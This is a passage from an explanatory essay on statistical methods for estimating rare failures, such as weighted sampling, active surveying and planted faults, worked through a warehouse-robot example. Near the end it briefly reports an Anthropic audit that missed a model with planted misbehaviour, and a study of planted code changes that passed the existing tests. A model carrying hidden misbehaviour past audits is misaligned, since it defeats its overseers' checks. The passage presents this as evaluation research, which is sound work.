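Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 scenarios as suspicious, and these contain 15 of the 20 close passes. It draws half its runs from the flagged scenarios and half from the other 900. The expected hit rate is 7.8%, almost four times the true rate of 2%. Weighting the close passes corrects this. Each flagged scenario has a 0.5% chance of selection on each draw, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling, so a close pass there counts as 0.2. A close pass among the other 900 counts as 1.8. The expected weighted rate is 0.075 × 0.2 + 0.0028 × 1.8 = 0.02, which matches the true rate.

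A single night can still give a poor estimate. Fifty draws have only a 13% chance of including any of the five close passes outside the suspicious group. If they include none, the estimate will average about 1.5%, and each one they do include adds 3.6 percentage points.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, reduce this variation by combining the weights with a surrogate's predictions. For each run, they calculate

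estimate = average prediction for the whole list + weight × (result − prediction for this scenario)

and then average these estimates over all the runs. If the average prediction is 3%, and a suspicious scenario with a prediction of 40% turns out to contain a close pass, the estimate from that run is 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.15. The same scenario with a safe result would give 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.05. The average over many runs is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, and a good surrogate makes it more precise. On language-model benchmarks, the method needed up to five times fewer questions than uniform random sampling for the same precision.

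The method requires every scenario to have some chance of selection on every draw, including scenarios already drawn. The usual acquisition functions, such as expected improvement and greedy active search, break this condition because they always run the top-ranked scenario. Every other scenario has zero probability of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. Wu and colleagues avoid this by spreading a small part of the probability, 5% by default, evenly over the whole list.

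Their confidence intervals are also only approximate, and they rely on a large number of runs. The researchers tried a standard bound that holds for any number of runs, but with 1,200 questions it gave a margin of ±1.57 for a rate between 0 and 1, which is too wide to be useful. A designer with 50 runs should treat the approximate interval with caution.

### Choosing tests to estimate a proportion

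*Active surveying* chooses tests in order to estimate how many targets the list contains. Garnett and colleagues define its utility as

utility = −(variance of the estimated number of targets)

so the best test is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about the total. Suppose ten warehouse scenarios always share a label and have a 10% chance of being close passes. The number of close passes among them is either 0 or 10, with a variance of 10² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. An unrelated scenario with a 50% chance has a variance of only 0.25. Greedy active search would run the unrelated scenario because it is more likely to be a find. Active surveying would run one of the ten, because that result settles all of them.

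Garnett and colleagues used their list of research papers to compare active surveying with picking papers at random and with picking those whose labels were most uncertain. All three methods did about equally well at first, but by the end of the 75 tests, active surveying assigned more probability to the true proportion than either alternative.

The method does not try to draw a representative sample, so its estimate depends on the surrogate. If the ten scenarios don't really share a label, one safe run will wrongly remove all ten from the estimate. ProEval's estimates of a language model's failure rate also depend on a surrogate. The designer could check such an estimate against a small random sample before relying on it.

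All three methods estimate the share of listed scenarios that end in a close pass, which may differ from the share of real warehouse drives that do. If each of the 20 close-pass scenarios comes up on one drive in 10,000, close passes happen on 0.2% of drives, even though they make up 2% of the list. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore weights scenarios by how likely they are in operation. One of its acquisition functions multiplies this likelihood by the Gaussian process's standard deviation, so the search favours common scenarios whose outcomes are uncertain. To use this weighting, the designer needs a good estimate of how often each scenario occurs.

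### When the search finds nothing

If 50 random runs contain no close pass, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%. A search that finds nothing in 50 runs gives no such limit, because all of its runs may have come from a safe part of the list. *Part-X* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of falsification methods, which can't guarantee that there are no faults when the allowed tests run out. Its algorithm estimates the probability that faults exist and identifies the regions where they may be.

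A search that finds no faults should reassure the designer more if it was likely to find any fault that existed. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot has a particular fault. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 44% if the search would detect the fault 20% of the time, and to 9% if it would detect the fault 90% of the time.

*Coverage* is one sign of how thorough the search was. The designer can assess it by checking how far each untested scenario is from the nearest tested one. In the warehouse, the designer would need at least 64 well-spaced runs to put every scenario within one step of a tested one on load, walking speed and timing. Those runs would probably catch a fault that affects a wide range of loads and speeds, but they could easily miss one that occurs in a single scenario, because they leave 936 scenarios untested.

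The result is also more reassuring if the smallest gap in any run was 1.2 metres than if several runs came within 0.55 metres.

A designer can use a *calibrated* surrogate to estimate how many close passes remain in the scenarios that the search didn't run. Calibration means that the predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so about 5% of the scenarios with a predicted 5% chance of a close pass contain one. The designer can add up the probabilities for all the untested scenarios to get the expected number of remaining close passes. If the probabilities average 0.1% over 950 scenarios, the expected number is 0.95. The chance that at least one remains is about 61% if the scenarios are independent.

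The designer should check calibration on random runs, because the search's own runs come mostly from places where the predictions were high or uncertain. But showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 random runs without a close pass. If the list has 1,000 scenarios, running them all would be easier.

### Planting faults with a known answer

The designer can directly measure how likely a search is to detect a fault by planting faults. In the warehouse, the designer could make 20 copies of the robot's software, each with one deliberate fault, such as braking half a second late with certain loads, and run the usual 50-run search on each copy. If the search finds all 20 faults, the designer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of faults like these. The check would take 20 nights, so it suits a search the designer plans to use many times.

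Planted faults have to be realistic. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 changes in software projects, such as replacing an exact-match score with one that accepts similar meanings. Each change had to pass the project's existing tests and fail a new test written to expose it, so passing the existing tests was no evidence that the code was free of these faults.

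The researchers asked eight language models to find the changes. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the models described the changes, the best scored 0.69 when it worked from the code and documents alone and 0.73 with a method that organised the evidence into a graph. The reviewers were models, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these faults people would find.

People can only plant faults they have thought of, and real faults may be harder to find. Planting faults can still be a useful check, though. When Anthropic audited a model with planted misbehaviour, the audit missed it, which revealed a gap in the method.

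The designer also has to recognise a fault after the search has found it, and planted faults can test this too. The software could include a few known faulty runs in each morning's ten clips and record how many the designer notices. If the search shows the designer a faulty run 90% of the time, and the designer recognises it 54% of the time, the rate in the computer-use study, together they would detect the fault about 49% of the time. If a fault was 50% likely before the review and the designer reports that nothing is wrong, the probability of a fault falls only to 34%. It would fall to 9% if the designer never missed a fault.
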